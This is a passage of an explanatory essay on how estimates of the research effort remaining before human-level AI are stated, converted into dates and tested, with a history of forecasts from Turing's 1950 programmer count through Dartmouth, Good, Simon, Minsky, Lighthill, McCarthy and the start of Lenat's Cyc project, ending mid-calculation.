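# How much research remains before human-level AI: estimates since 1950 and how they fared

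## What an estimate of remaining research effort states

An estimate of remaining research effort is a figure for how much work researchers still have to do to build an AI system of some stated ability. The usual unit is the person-year, which is one full-time researcher working for one year. A graduate-year is the same unit with a graduate student as the worker. A timeline, by contrast, is a forecast of the calendar date when the system will arrive. Researchers have offered both since the beginnings of the field. In 1950, Alan Turing wrote of sixty programmers working for fifty years, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks converts to 3,000 programmer-years. People still use the same units to argue about how much work remains.

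A typical estimate is that a hundred graduate-student years of work would produce superhuman AI. This would be remarkable if true, because fifty students could do that much work in two years. But nobody can check the estimate or turn it into a date until whoever makes it explains what "superhuman" means, who the workers are, which ideas they start from, and what resources they have besides their own time.

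An estimate of remaining research effort needs an endpoint. Human-level AI, loosely defined, can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and the research needed to get from one to the other might be trivial or enormous. Some definitions also include cost. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts programs as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if they can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human would cost. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

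Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the estimate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, but gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years. Full automation was defined as the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every job, so it is hard to see what further research would take another 77 years.

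A graduate-year is not a standard unit either, because graduate students differ in ability. Person-years can be added together only if several ordinary researchers can do whatever one very good researcher can. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers would replace one genius. If the field lacks a single hard idea, the right person might need far less than a hundred graduate-years to find it, while everyone else might need far more.

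An estimate also has a starting point, and quoting the number without it changes the claim. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes estimates that perhaps 0–30 person-years of research lie between the first impressive results of a new paradigm (a family of AI methods that share a basic design) and superintelligence. He leaves out the research needed to get those first results, which he expects to be most of the work.

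Dead ends raise a similar problem. Suppose there are ten plausible approaches, exactly one of which works, and each takes a hundred graduate-years to try properly. If nobody can tell beforehand which one works, trying them one after another would take five and a half attempts on average, or 550 graduate-years. A historian counting only the successful attempt could correctly write that a hundred graduate-years was enough, but only the larger figure is useful for planning.

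The remaining conditions are mostly material. Students need salaries and computers. Chan and colleagues point out that finding and testing a software advance takes computing power, and a large training run can last three months or more. If the necessary machines will not exist for another decade, it doesn't help much that the students could finish their part in two years.

### From effort to a date

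Now suppose the claimant has settled all of that. Let *N* people together make *N*^λ units of progress a year, where one unit is what one person working alone gets through in a year. If *R* units remain, the time needed is

*T* = *R* / *N*^λ years.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well people work side by side. At λ = 1 a team of ten is exactly ten times as fast as one person. Below 1 there is a parallelisation penalty, meaning that doubling the team less than doubles progress; at λ = 0.5, doubling it adds only about 41%. Here is what happens to a hundred units of work:

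| Team | Time at λ = 1 | Time at λ = 0.5 | Person-years paid for at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years | 100 |
| 10 | 10 years | about 32 years | about 320 |
| 100 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | about 5 weeks | about 3.2 years | about 3,200 |

The last column depends on the team size assumed in the estimate. Once there is a penalty, the number of person-years a project takes depends on how many people work on it at once, so "a hundred graduate-years" is no longer a fixed amount of work. The table treats it as one student working for a hundred years, but the claimant may have pictured ten students working for ten years. At λ = 0.5, those ten would make about 32 units of progress, not a hundred, and a thousand people could do the same in one year. If the claimant pictured a hundred students working for one year, a thousand people would need less than four months.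 Without a stated team size, the same hundred graduate-years can therefore mean 3.2 years, one year or less than four months for a thousand people at the same λ.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives a reason to expect a penalty by contrasting research with ordinary production. Doubling everything a factory uses at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. But a research result that two teams find separately is worth hardly more than one found once. Extra researchers help only to the extent that people can divide the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

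How far that is possible depends on the structure of the problem. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers when a heavily funded sprint could reach AGI, argues that money speeds up research when there are several approaches to try in parallel, but generally much less when researchers must solve the sub-problems in order. Slow feedback also limits how fast the whole project can go, for example when a system has to train for a long time in the physical world.

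*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the pessimistic side of this much further. In its model, new insights are produced wholly in series, so adding more AI researchers does not help. Only faster thinking does, and a system thinking a hundred times as fast as a person could compress a year of insight into a few days. This seems too strong wherever part of the difficulty is search. If each of the ten indistinguishable approaches in the earlier example takes one person a hundred years, ten people who each pick a different approach will certainly have the answer after a hundred years, while one person working alone needs 550 on average. Ten times the staff therefore gives a speed-up of 5.5, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74, so the penalty is real but far from complete.

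That figure comes from a toy example, and measuring λ in a real field is much harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) singles out the lack of good estimates of the returns to research effort at the frontier of AI. Chan and colleagues average existing estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40, which would mean no penalty at all: doubling the researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6. They give reasons for caution. The underlying study measured the workforce by counting the distinct authors of published papers, so the answer depends on where one draws the borders of a subfield. Computing power was also growing rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress that the calculation credits to researchers may really belong to the chips. (Their equation also has a term for ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances, which the simple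 formula above leaves out.)

Another reason to doubt the formula's result at 1.40 is that a thousand people would finish a hundred years of work in a little over two days. Trammell's main objection is to this kind of extrapolation. In the standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Yet no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He proposes instead that there is a ceiling at any moment on how much research effort people can usefully apply at once, and that progress depends on the effort available or on the ceiling, whichever is lower. If only fifty students can work usefully on our hundred graduate-years, a thousand students would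 take two years at λ = 1, the same as fifty. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise the ceiling, but people have to develop those tools first.

The ceiling matters more if machines join the workforce, since the leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If each counted as one graduate student, they would finish the hundred graduate-years of work in under three minutes. That is almost certainly wrong, so a person-year of machine labour cannot simply be added to a person-year of human labour.

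Team size also changes over time. Ten people at λ = 1 need ten years, but less than three and a half if the team doubles every year. A forecaster who wants a date therefore also has to forecast how the team will grow, and the available assumptions differ widely. In the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, doubling about every five months. The number of human researchers grows by 4% a year, so it takes almost eighteen years to double. Two people who agree on the remaining effort but assume such different growth rates could disagree by decades about the date.

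### Why such claims are hard to refute

Suppose the field now spends several thousand person-years and no superhuman AI appears. This would not refute the hundred-graduate-year claim if the claimant meant a hundred graduate-years *on the right approach*, because the claimant could reply that nobody had tried that approach.

This reply is annoying but fair. Someone might think it 50% likely that one of the ten approaches leads to superhuman AI in a hundred graduate-years, but have no idea which. If the field then spends 5,000 person-years on one approach without success, Bayes' rule says this person's confidence should drop from 50% to about 47%. If the field had instead spent a hundred person-years on each of nine approaches, 900 in all, without success, their confidence should have dropped to about 9%. The strength of the evidence against the claim depends on how many different approaches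 people have tried properly, and total spending is a poor guide to that.

Davidson gets a related result for calendar time. He treats each year since 1956, when AI research got its name and first workshop, as a trial that might have produced AGI. On his central settings, the chance of success in the first year is one in 300. After 65 years of failure, the chance for the next year falls only to about one in 365. Anyone who expected the problem to be hard has learned little from the failure so far, and Davidson concludes that it is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon.

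Neither failures on other paths nor success on a longer one would refute the claim that some path to superhuman AI takes a hundred person-years. If a company built a superintelligence after a million person-years of work on language models, a shorter path might still have existed. Cautious estimates are easier to refute. If one team built superhuman AI with less work, that would disprove the claim that it needs *at least* a million person-years.

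Conditions about dates work in much the same way. In a 1959 report that Open Philanthropy quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it happened within the next hundred years. Read strictly, that means between 1972 and 1989. A critic who saw no such brain in 1990 could say that Good's guess would never come true, but not yet that it was false, because if nobody builds one by 2059, the condition fails and the guess doesn't apply.

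The best test of the estimate of a hundred graduate-years is to have the claimant name the approach, the starting point and the endpoint in advance, and then have a competent team with enough computing power follow that approach. If the team uses several times the stated effort without reaching the endpoint, that counts against the estimate. The claimant also has to name the team's size, because the parallelisation penalty could otherwise excuse a failure. A thousand people working for a year spend a thousand person-years, but at λ = 0.5 they make only about 32 units of progress, so the claimant could fairly object that they stopped a third of the way through.

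Evidence about obstacles can also bear on an estimate before anyone has spent the full amount of effort. Byrnes describes what his opponents would have to find, which is some bottleneck that lets a new paradigm do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence "even after hundreds of person-years of experimentation". He sees no candidate. If researchers working on such a paradigm ran into such a bottleneck, it would seriously undermine his estimate.

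### How people arrive at a figure

In the oldest method, someone who knows the field names a number based on judgement. Others list what a finished system still lacks and estimate the effort each item will take. An estimate can also count innovations instead of years of work. One such estimate appears in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. His best guess is that superintelligence will take zero to two more innovations as significant as transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models. Converting that into a date would require knowing how often such innovations occur.

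Another method is to estimate what share of the distance researchers have covered and assume they will continue at the same pace. If they covered 10% in twenty years, another 180 years remain. These methods mostly take an inside view, which builds the estimate from the details of the problem. An outside view relies instead on how similar efforts turned out. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much labour and computing power AI research had used, and that AGI had not arrived. With models of research input, forecasters write progress as an equation in researchers and computing power, fit it to past data, and solve it for the date human-level AI arrives.

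## Early estimates in workers, weeks and dollars, 1950 to 1980

Turing (1950) arrived at sixty programmers through a short calculation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed the imitation game as a test for machines. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected engineers to supply good enough hardware, so the remaining work was mostly programming. To estimate how much, he needed the length of the finished program and the speed at which people could write it.

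For the length he started from the brain. Estimates of its storage capacity at the time ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and guessed that most of this storage holds visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if the game took more than 10^9 digits, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, or half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain. For the speed he used his own, about a thousand digits of program a day. This gives

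10^9 digits / 1,000 digits per day = 1,000,000 days of work.

Sixty people working every day for fifty years would put in 3,000 person-years, or about 1.1 million days. The job needs about a million days of work, which at 250 working days a year is 4,000 person-years, or about 67 years for the same sixty people.

Turing added the condition "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", meaning that the programmers never abandon a design or rewrite a routine. He also assumed that sixty programmers write sixty times as fast as one. With a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5, they would do the work of only about 7.7 programmers and need almost 390 years. But the guess about the program's length matters most, because the labour grows in proportion to it. The same method gives 30,000 person-years for a program of 10^10 digits and three billion for one of 10^15.

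Turing's assumption about computer storage held up better than his assumption about speed. By 2000 an ordinary desktop computer could store more than 10^9 binary digits. But Turing also thought that computers probably didn't need to get any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The computers of the time did one small operation after another, while a large fraction of the brain's cells work at once. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made this point in a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so on the crudest count, a machine that does one thing at a time with parts a thousand times faster is still tens of millions of times too slow.

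The assumption that people would write the program by hand failed most completely, and Turing himself didn't believe it. After estimating that the work would take sixty people, he remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain contains little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. He assumed that teaching it would then take about as much work as teaching a human child.

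Turing's estimate leaves out the work of finding the right child program, including the dead ends. He said that nobody should expect a good one at the first attempt, and that an experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Today's language models are much closer to the child machine than to the hand-written program, since people write a learning procedure and the model learns most of the rest from training data. The 3,000 person-years are therefore an estimate for writing the program by hand, a method that Turing advised against, and nobody has ever tried to put that much work into it.

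Turing separately believed that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. This would require much less than human-level AI. No program had done it by 2000, but language models did in the 2020s. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

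### Two summer projects

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked for money for ten people to study artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College for two months, a total of 20 person-months, or about 1.7 person-years. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four thought that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer, but they did not say it would solve any of them. People often retell the proposal, inaccurately, as a plan to build a thinking machine in one summer.

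Read literally, this is a modest promise, and one result might have fulfilled it. The Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, could prove theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. But the three had developed it at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force think tank, and Newell and Simon went to Dartmouth to report on their work, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The best candidate for a significant advance therefore came from work done before the workshop. McCarthy had clearly hoped for more than such an advance. At a conference in 2006, he said the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

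The proposal also shows why McCarthy and his colleagues asked for so little labour. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. Still, they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, whose memory held 73,728 binary digits. Turing had guessed that the imitation game would need about 14,000 times as much. If the Dartmouth group was right about the obstacle, either Turing's guess was far too high or a very clever program could do without nearly all of that memory.

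*AI prediction case study 1*, a later reassessment of the proposal, finds this confidence understandable. The organisers had a record of making simple models of complicated problems and turning those models into useful machines. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and there was no particular reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder. But philosophers had long pointed out the subtleties of the human mind, and the early successes of formal models might have come on the easier problems. The reassessment concludes that the organisers could have fixed their text by admitting that they didn't know which parts would be hard.

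A reader's comment below the reassessment makes a different criticism, which seems to me closer to the mark for estimates of effort.

The commenter says Dartmouth was more like an industrial project estimate, with a scope, a staff and a schedule, than a long-range forecast, and that people often fit such estimates to the available budget and deadline instead of basing them on the task. Dartmouth's two months, for example, is about the length of a university's summer break. The Rockefeller Foundation's officers were sceptical but gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' salaries and expenses.

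In the summer of 1966, the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also took on a single component, assigning its summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. Four years later, vision was still far from finished. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) wanted a program that could make sense of a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones. They told their funder, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), that current systems worked well only on "artificially and geometrically clean" scenes, with very simple objects and few shadows or reflections.

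Minsky and Papert explained that earlier programs had worked through a fixed series of stages: take in the raw image, sharpen the contours, find the edges, group the edges into objects, and name the objects. Every stage made mistakes. Researchers had mostly tried to improve the stages one at a time, but the results had never been satisfactory under real-world conditions. Minsky and Papert now wanted the stages to correct one another. If a line gradually disappeared, for example, the program might infer that the surface was smooth and shiny and that the line was only a reflection, and use this to identify the object. So the summer's estimate was based on the wrong list of tasks, and more hours alone would not have been enough. The researchers learned this by working through the list.

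### Good's estimates in dollars

I. J. Good, the mathematician whose guess of 1959 appeared above, is unusual among the early forecasters because he priced the machine as well as dating it. He also repeated the exercise, which makes it possible to see how his expectations moved. Muehlhauser collected these statements from Good's papers:

| Year | What Good expected | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
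| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) | $100 million, for a machine that can design a better one |
| 1962 | A machine that learns its own construction and designs a far better one | 1978 | 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars (about $50 million to $5 billion) |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, far beyond any person in all intellectual activities | More probable than not by 2000 | – |
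| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 ± 10 | – |

Good based his 1962 guess on an argument from evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would cost many times as much to build as the lizard but should then be achievable, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor.

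Evolutionary time is a doubtful measure of engineering effort, though, because evolution was not directed toward producing mathematicians. In 1962, for example, computers could calculate far better than any lizard but could not see as well as one.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from sixteen years to twenty-four. This comparison is rough because the endpoints differ slightly. Even the latest date in his 1970 range, 2004, passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

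Dollar estimates can be checked against actual spending, which is rarely possible with labour estimates. The middle of Good's 1962 range is about $500 million, and spending that by 1978 would have taken about $31 million a year. In the 1960s Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, gave AI roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, according to the National Research Council. Good's schedule would have needed about forty laboratories with AI budgets of that size. ARPA had four main centres, at MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute.

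A defender of Good could therefore say that nobody paid for the machine he described. This defence gets weaker with time, because the AI industry had grown to billions of dollars by 1988 and still hadn't built it. But most of the excitement then was about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem, and hardly anyone was spending money on artificial lizards.

### What Simon and Minsky predicted

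In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this last prediction, but the ten-year predictions he made alongside it suggest that he meant decades at most.

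The chess prediction is the easiest to check. A computer did not beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, so it took forty years rather than the ten Simon predicted. As late as 1972, the best programs played at the level of an experienced amateur in an English county club, and chess masters beat them easily, according to Lighthill's report to Britain's Science Research Council, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972).

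Chess seemed a good milestone because many early researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would also have found the core of human intelligence, and could then apply the same principles to other problems. That belief was false, so the work left on chess did not show how much was left on everything else. Lighthill observed that the chess programs of his day judged positions with a formula that people had built from their own knowledge of the game, while the computer contributed mainly speed. Deep Blue also combined very fast search with human chess knowledge, and its victory did not bring general intelligence.

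Simon's most famous prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser argues that the passage around it makes the prediction less extreme. Simon was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at. He expected people to keep jobs in rough and changeable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving machinery, as well as some problem solving and some face-to-face services.

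That context only partly excuses Simon's prediction. He said that by 1980 machines would be technically able to do everything, and they weren't. But he was not predicting HLMI as later surveys define it, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. Comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even when machines can do everything, because a machine's time may be more valuable elsewhere.

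Minsky's predictions are vaguer. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline falls between 1992 and 1997. He did not estimate the workforce or budget this would require.

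### The disputed quotation of 1970

In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon after that have incalculable powers. Darrach added that other researchers found this somewhat wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years. Minsky said he never made the three-to-eight-year prediction, though it is the one people most often hold against him.

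Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, according to two histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or taken completely out of context.

The rest of the article seems unreliable too. Darrach misspelt the name of Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

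Most of this evidence comes from people who had reason to be embarrassed, and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. The funding proposal that Minsky and Papert wrote in December 1970, a month after the article, is better evidence. They told ARPA that whenever a task called for an understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". Someone could write this and still expect a machine with an average adult's intelligence by 1978, but that would be odd. Minsky might have said something optimistic that Darrach then exaggerated. Either way, the quotation is too unreliable to count as a forecast.

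Some researchers did hold views nearly as bold. Lighthill reported that in 1972 "able and respected scientists" were writing to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale base of knowledge. Some also wrote that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill didn't name the scientists.

### What the rest of the field expected

The famous optimists were a small part of the field. Most early AI papers include no forecast of the field's progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write their expectations down. Those who did were sometimes very wary of giving precise figures. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later directed ARPA's computing office, cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left about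 five years to develop close partnerships between people and computers and fifteen years to use them, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

The only survey from the period gives a better idea of how opinion was spread. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. They had said in 1972 when they expected computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level:

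| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The middle respondent expected human-level systems sometime between 1992 and 2022, much later than Simon's 1980 or Good's 1978. The 27% who answered twenty years or less were wrong. The largest group chose more than fifty years, and they were right that such systems would not arrive by 2022, on any demanding definition of adult human intelligence.

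An answer of "more than 50 years" is weak evidence of foresight, because it covered everything from 2023 to never and was by far the safest choice. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Still, only about 18 of the 67 respondents in 1972 shared the optimism that people now tend to attribute to the whole field.

### Objections at the time

Outsiders also pressed the optimists for dates. At the same 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, listed some limits of existing programs. McCarthy replied that Pierce's picture was static, based on current machines and on practices that were in some cases already obsolete. Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. (A Samsung phone of the 2010s is about 2.9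 million times as fast as an IBM 704.) Minsky also offered bets about machines reading printed letters and handwriting. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

McCarthy's reply is fair but incomplete. Later programs needn't share the limits of current ones, but Pierce had seen that even if something is possible with better programs, they could take a long or short time to write, and neither McCarthy nor Minsky had estimated how long.

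Shannon had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he doubted that better programs would be enough. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single one has a simple function that anyone can describe. Such a computer might be "very difficult for humans to invent". His description is a fair match for the neural networks that now do both jobs. Yet in 1963 he expected no spectacular results from simulating nerve cells for a decade or two, and put more hope in heuristic programming, which relies on rules of thumb. He compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He also warned that forecasts of technology are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in straight lines and can't foresee sudden inventions.

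The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial critique in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. Programs of the time followed explicit rules, but Dreyfus argued that much human thinking does not. In his view, a good chess player, for example, notices which part of the board matters without checking every possible move. If he is right, success at games and puzzles is no sign that the same methods will soon reach general intelligence. Critics later called this mistaken inference the first-step fallacy.

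AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, and when they did they often misrepresented him. Histories of the field still differ on whether he deserved better. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents until he read the report. He now considers it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, but admits he can't know how it would have struck him without fifty years of hindsight.

Dreyfus caused part of the confusion himself. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the rule-based programs of the 1960s. The distinction matters for estimating the remaining effort, because a good idea could still make the work quick if only the rule-based approach is hopeless, but no amount of programming will help if no digital computer can be intelligent.

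In 1966 an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed machine translation and found that no general scientific text had been translated by machine and that none was "in immediate prospect". As a result, the US government cancelled all its funding for academic translation projects. The committee was right about the immediate prospect, and in 1972 Lighthill still saw no reason to change its conclusion. Shannon had given a likely reason for the difficulty in 1963, when he wrote that first-rate translation would require a program to have some notion of what the text means, and that this step might take time and significant innovation. Good machine translation arrived decades later, mostly from programs that learn from large collections of text.

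James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, made the broadest attack. The Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's opinion, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers before finishing his report in July 1972, which appeared in print in 1973. He saw respectable if disappointing progress in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He thought the general-purpose robots meant to connect the two had failed.

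Lighthill put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion. If a program chooses among ten moves at each step, it has to check 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and ten billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time. Programs avoided this only when people had given them a great deal of knowledge about one particular problem, and that knowledge was useless for others. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

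Lighthill said that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. This is a little unfair to the founders, since *AI prediction case study 1* points out that the Dartmouth proposers already knew exhaustive search was inefficient. They seem to have underestimated how much knowledge a program needs to avoid it. By 1970 Minsky and Papert largely agreed with Lighthill about this, and they called using many different kinds of knowledge in one system the most important problem in AI. Lighthill thought researchers should therefore specialise, while Minsky and Papert thought they should collect the knowledge and find ways to combine it.

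Some researchers answered Lighthill by pointing to a program written by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, which could converse in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table and stack them on instruction. Lighthill admired the work and devoted a postscript to it, but he noted that a large computer with very sophisticated programming could only just hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to stop anyone from extending the method to a much wider world.

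His own forecasts have a mixed record. He reported a general view that highly generalised systems able to learn and to use a large base of knowledge were not a realistic prospect for the twentieth century, which proved correct. He expected AI to split into specialised fields over the next 25 years, and during the 1970s many researchers did turn from general problem solvers to expert programs. But he also wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", and banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted, but by 1999 the National Research Council had presented speech recognition as one of AI's successes, with roots in early work by statisticians, engineers and information theorists.

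Pessimism of this kind can also slow progress by reducing the number of researchers. The British government used Lighthill's report as the basis for ending its support for AI research in all but two universities. It is hard to say how large this effect was for the field as a whole. Some histories date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, to around 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson regarded the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

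### McCarthy's Einsteins

By the late 1970s, McCarthy no longer measured the work remaining before AI in summers. A 1977 article that Muehlhauser found quotes him saying that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and believed that it would take five to 500 years. Minsky later recalled holding a similar view around 1970, with a range of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of him endorsing it is from 1981.

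McCarthy was obviously joking about the decimals, but his answer has a sensible structure. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, so 0.3 of it would be about $600 million in wartime dollars, close to the middle of Good's 1962 range. McCarthy's estimate of the labour was therefore not much larger than the optimists' estimates, but he was saying that most of the work could not usefully start until someone had the missing ideas.

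The order matters because once people know what to build, a government can hire thousands of engineers to finish sooner, but nobody can say in advance how many person-years a breakthrough like Einstein's will take.

McCarthy's range of five to 500 years shows how much uncertainty this adds. It equals 50 years, multiplied or divided by ten, whereas Good's 1959 estimate was 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5. McCarthy's range runs from 1982 to 2477, and only its lower end has been tested so far.

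## Projects that named a budget and spent it: Cyc and later small teams

McCarthy thought human-level AI needed scientific breakthroughs before a large engineering project. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, thought the engineering could start without them. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people type it in. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wrote that AI researchers had for years understood enough about representing knowledge and reasoning with it to do this, but "no one has sat down and done it". They estimated the work in person-years, and Lenat spent almost forty years on it, until his death in 2023. Cyc is therefore a rare case where such an estimate can be compared with the result.

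Lenat had come to his view through two earlier programs. The Automated Mathematician, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, but then stopped finding interesting ideas to try. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb and helped Lenat win a war-game tournament two years running, but it eventually stalled too. Lenat concluded that people avoid stalling because they know a vast number of ordinary things and can draw analogies from them. He did not expect a machine to pick up this knowledge by reading, because he thought a program needed most of it before it could read.

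### How Lenat's team priced common sense

The team used a one-volume desk encyclopedia as its sample of what people know. Such a book has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues estimated that these fell into about 400 types. Two articles were of the same type if someone could produce the second fairly easily by copying and editing the first. The articles on lions and tigers shared a type, for example, but those on cheese and cheesemaking did not. A few researchers would carefully encode one article of each type, and then ten to fifty lightly trained people would encode the other 99% by copying and editing those.

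The first encyclopedia article they encoded, about the fuel called coke, had only three sentences. The researchers first recorded its facts in a frame, a form with labelled slots for things like colour and hardness. They then moved each fact to the most general frame it applied to, so that a fact about all chemical processes would appear only once. Next they wrote down what the encyclopedia's author had assumed readers would know. For example, if you split a piece of coke, each half is still coke, and people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than what goes in. Explaining these facts could require others, but the researchers found that the chain soon ended in everyday physics, economics and human motives.

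Some of the missing knowledge was needed to connect one sentence to the next. In one of their examples, Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. To follow this, a program has to work out that Wellington was still alive and heard the news, which requires knowing that famous people's deaths become widely known, especially to their old enemies.

Lenat and colleagues assumed that a data enterer would encode one paragraph a day, which they called conservative. This gives

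30,000 paragraphs / 1 paragraph per day = 30,000 days of work,

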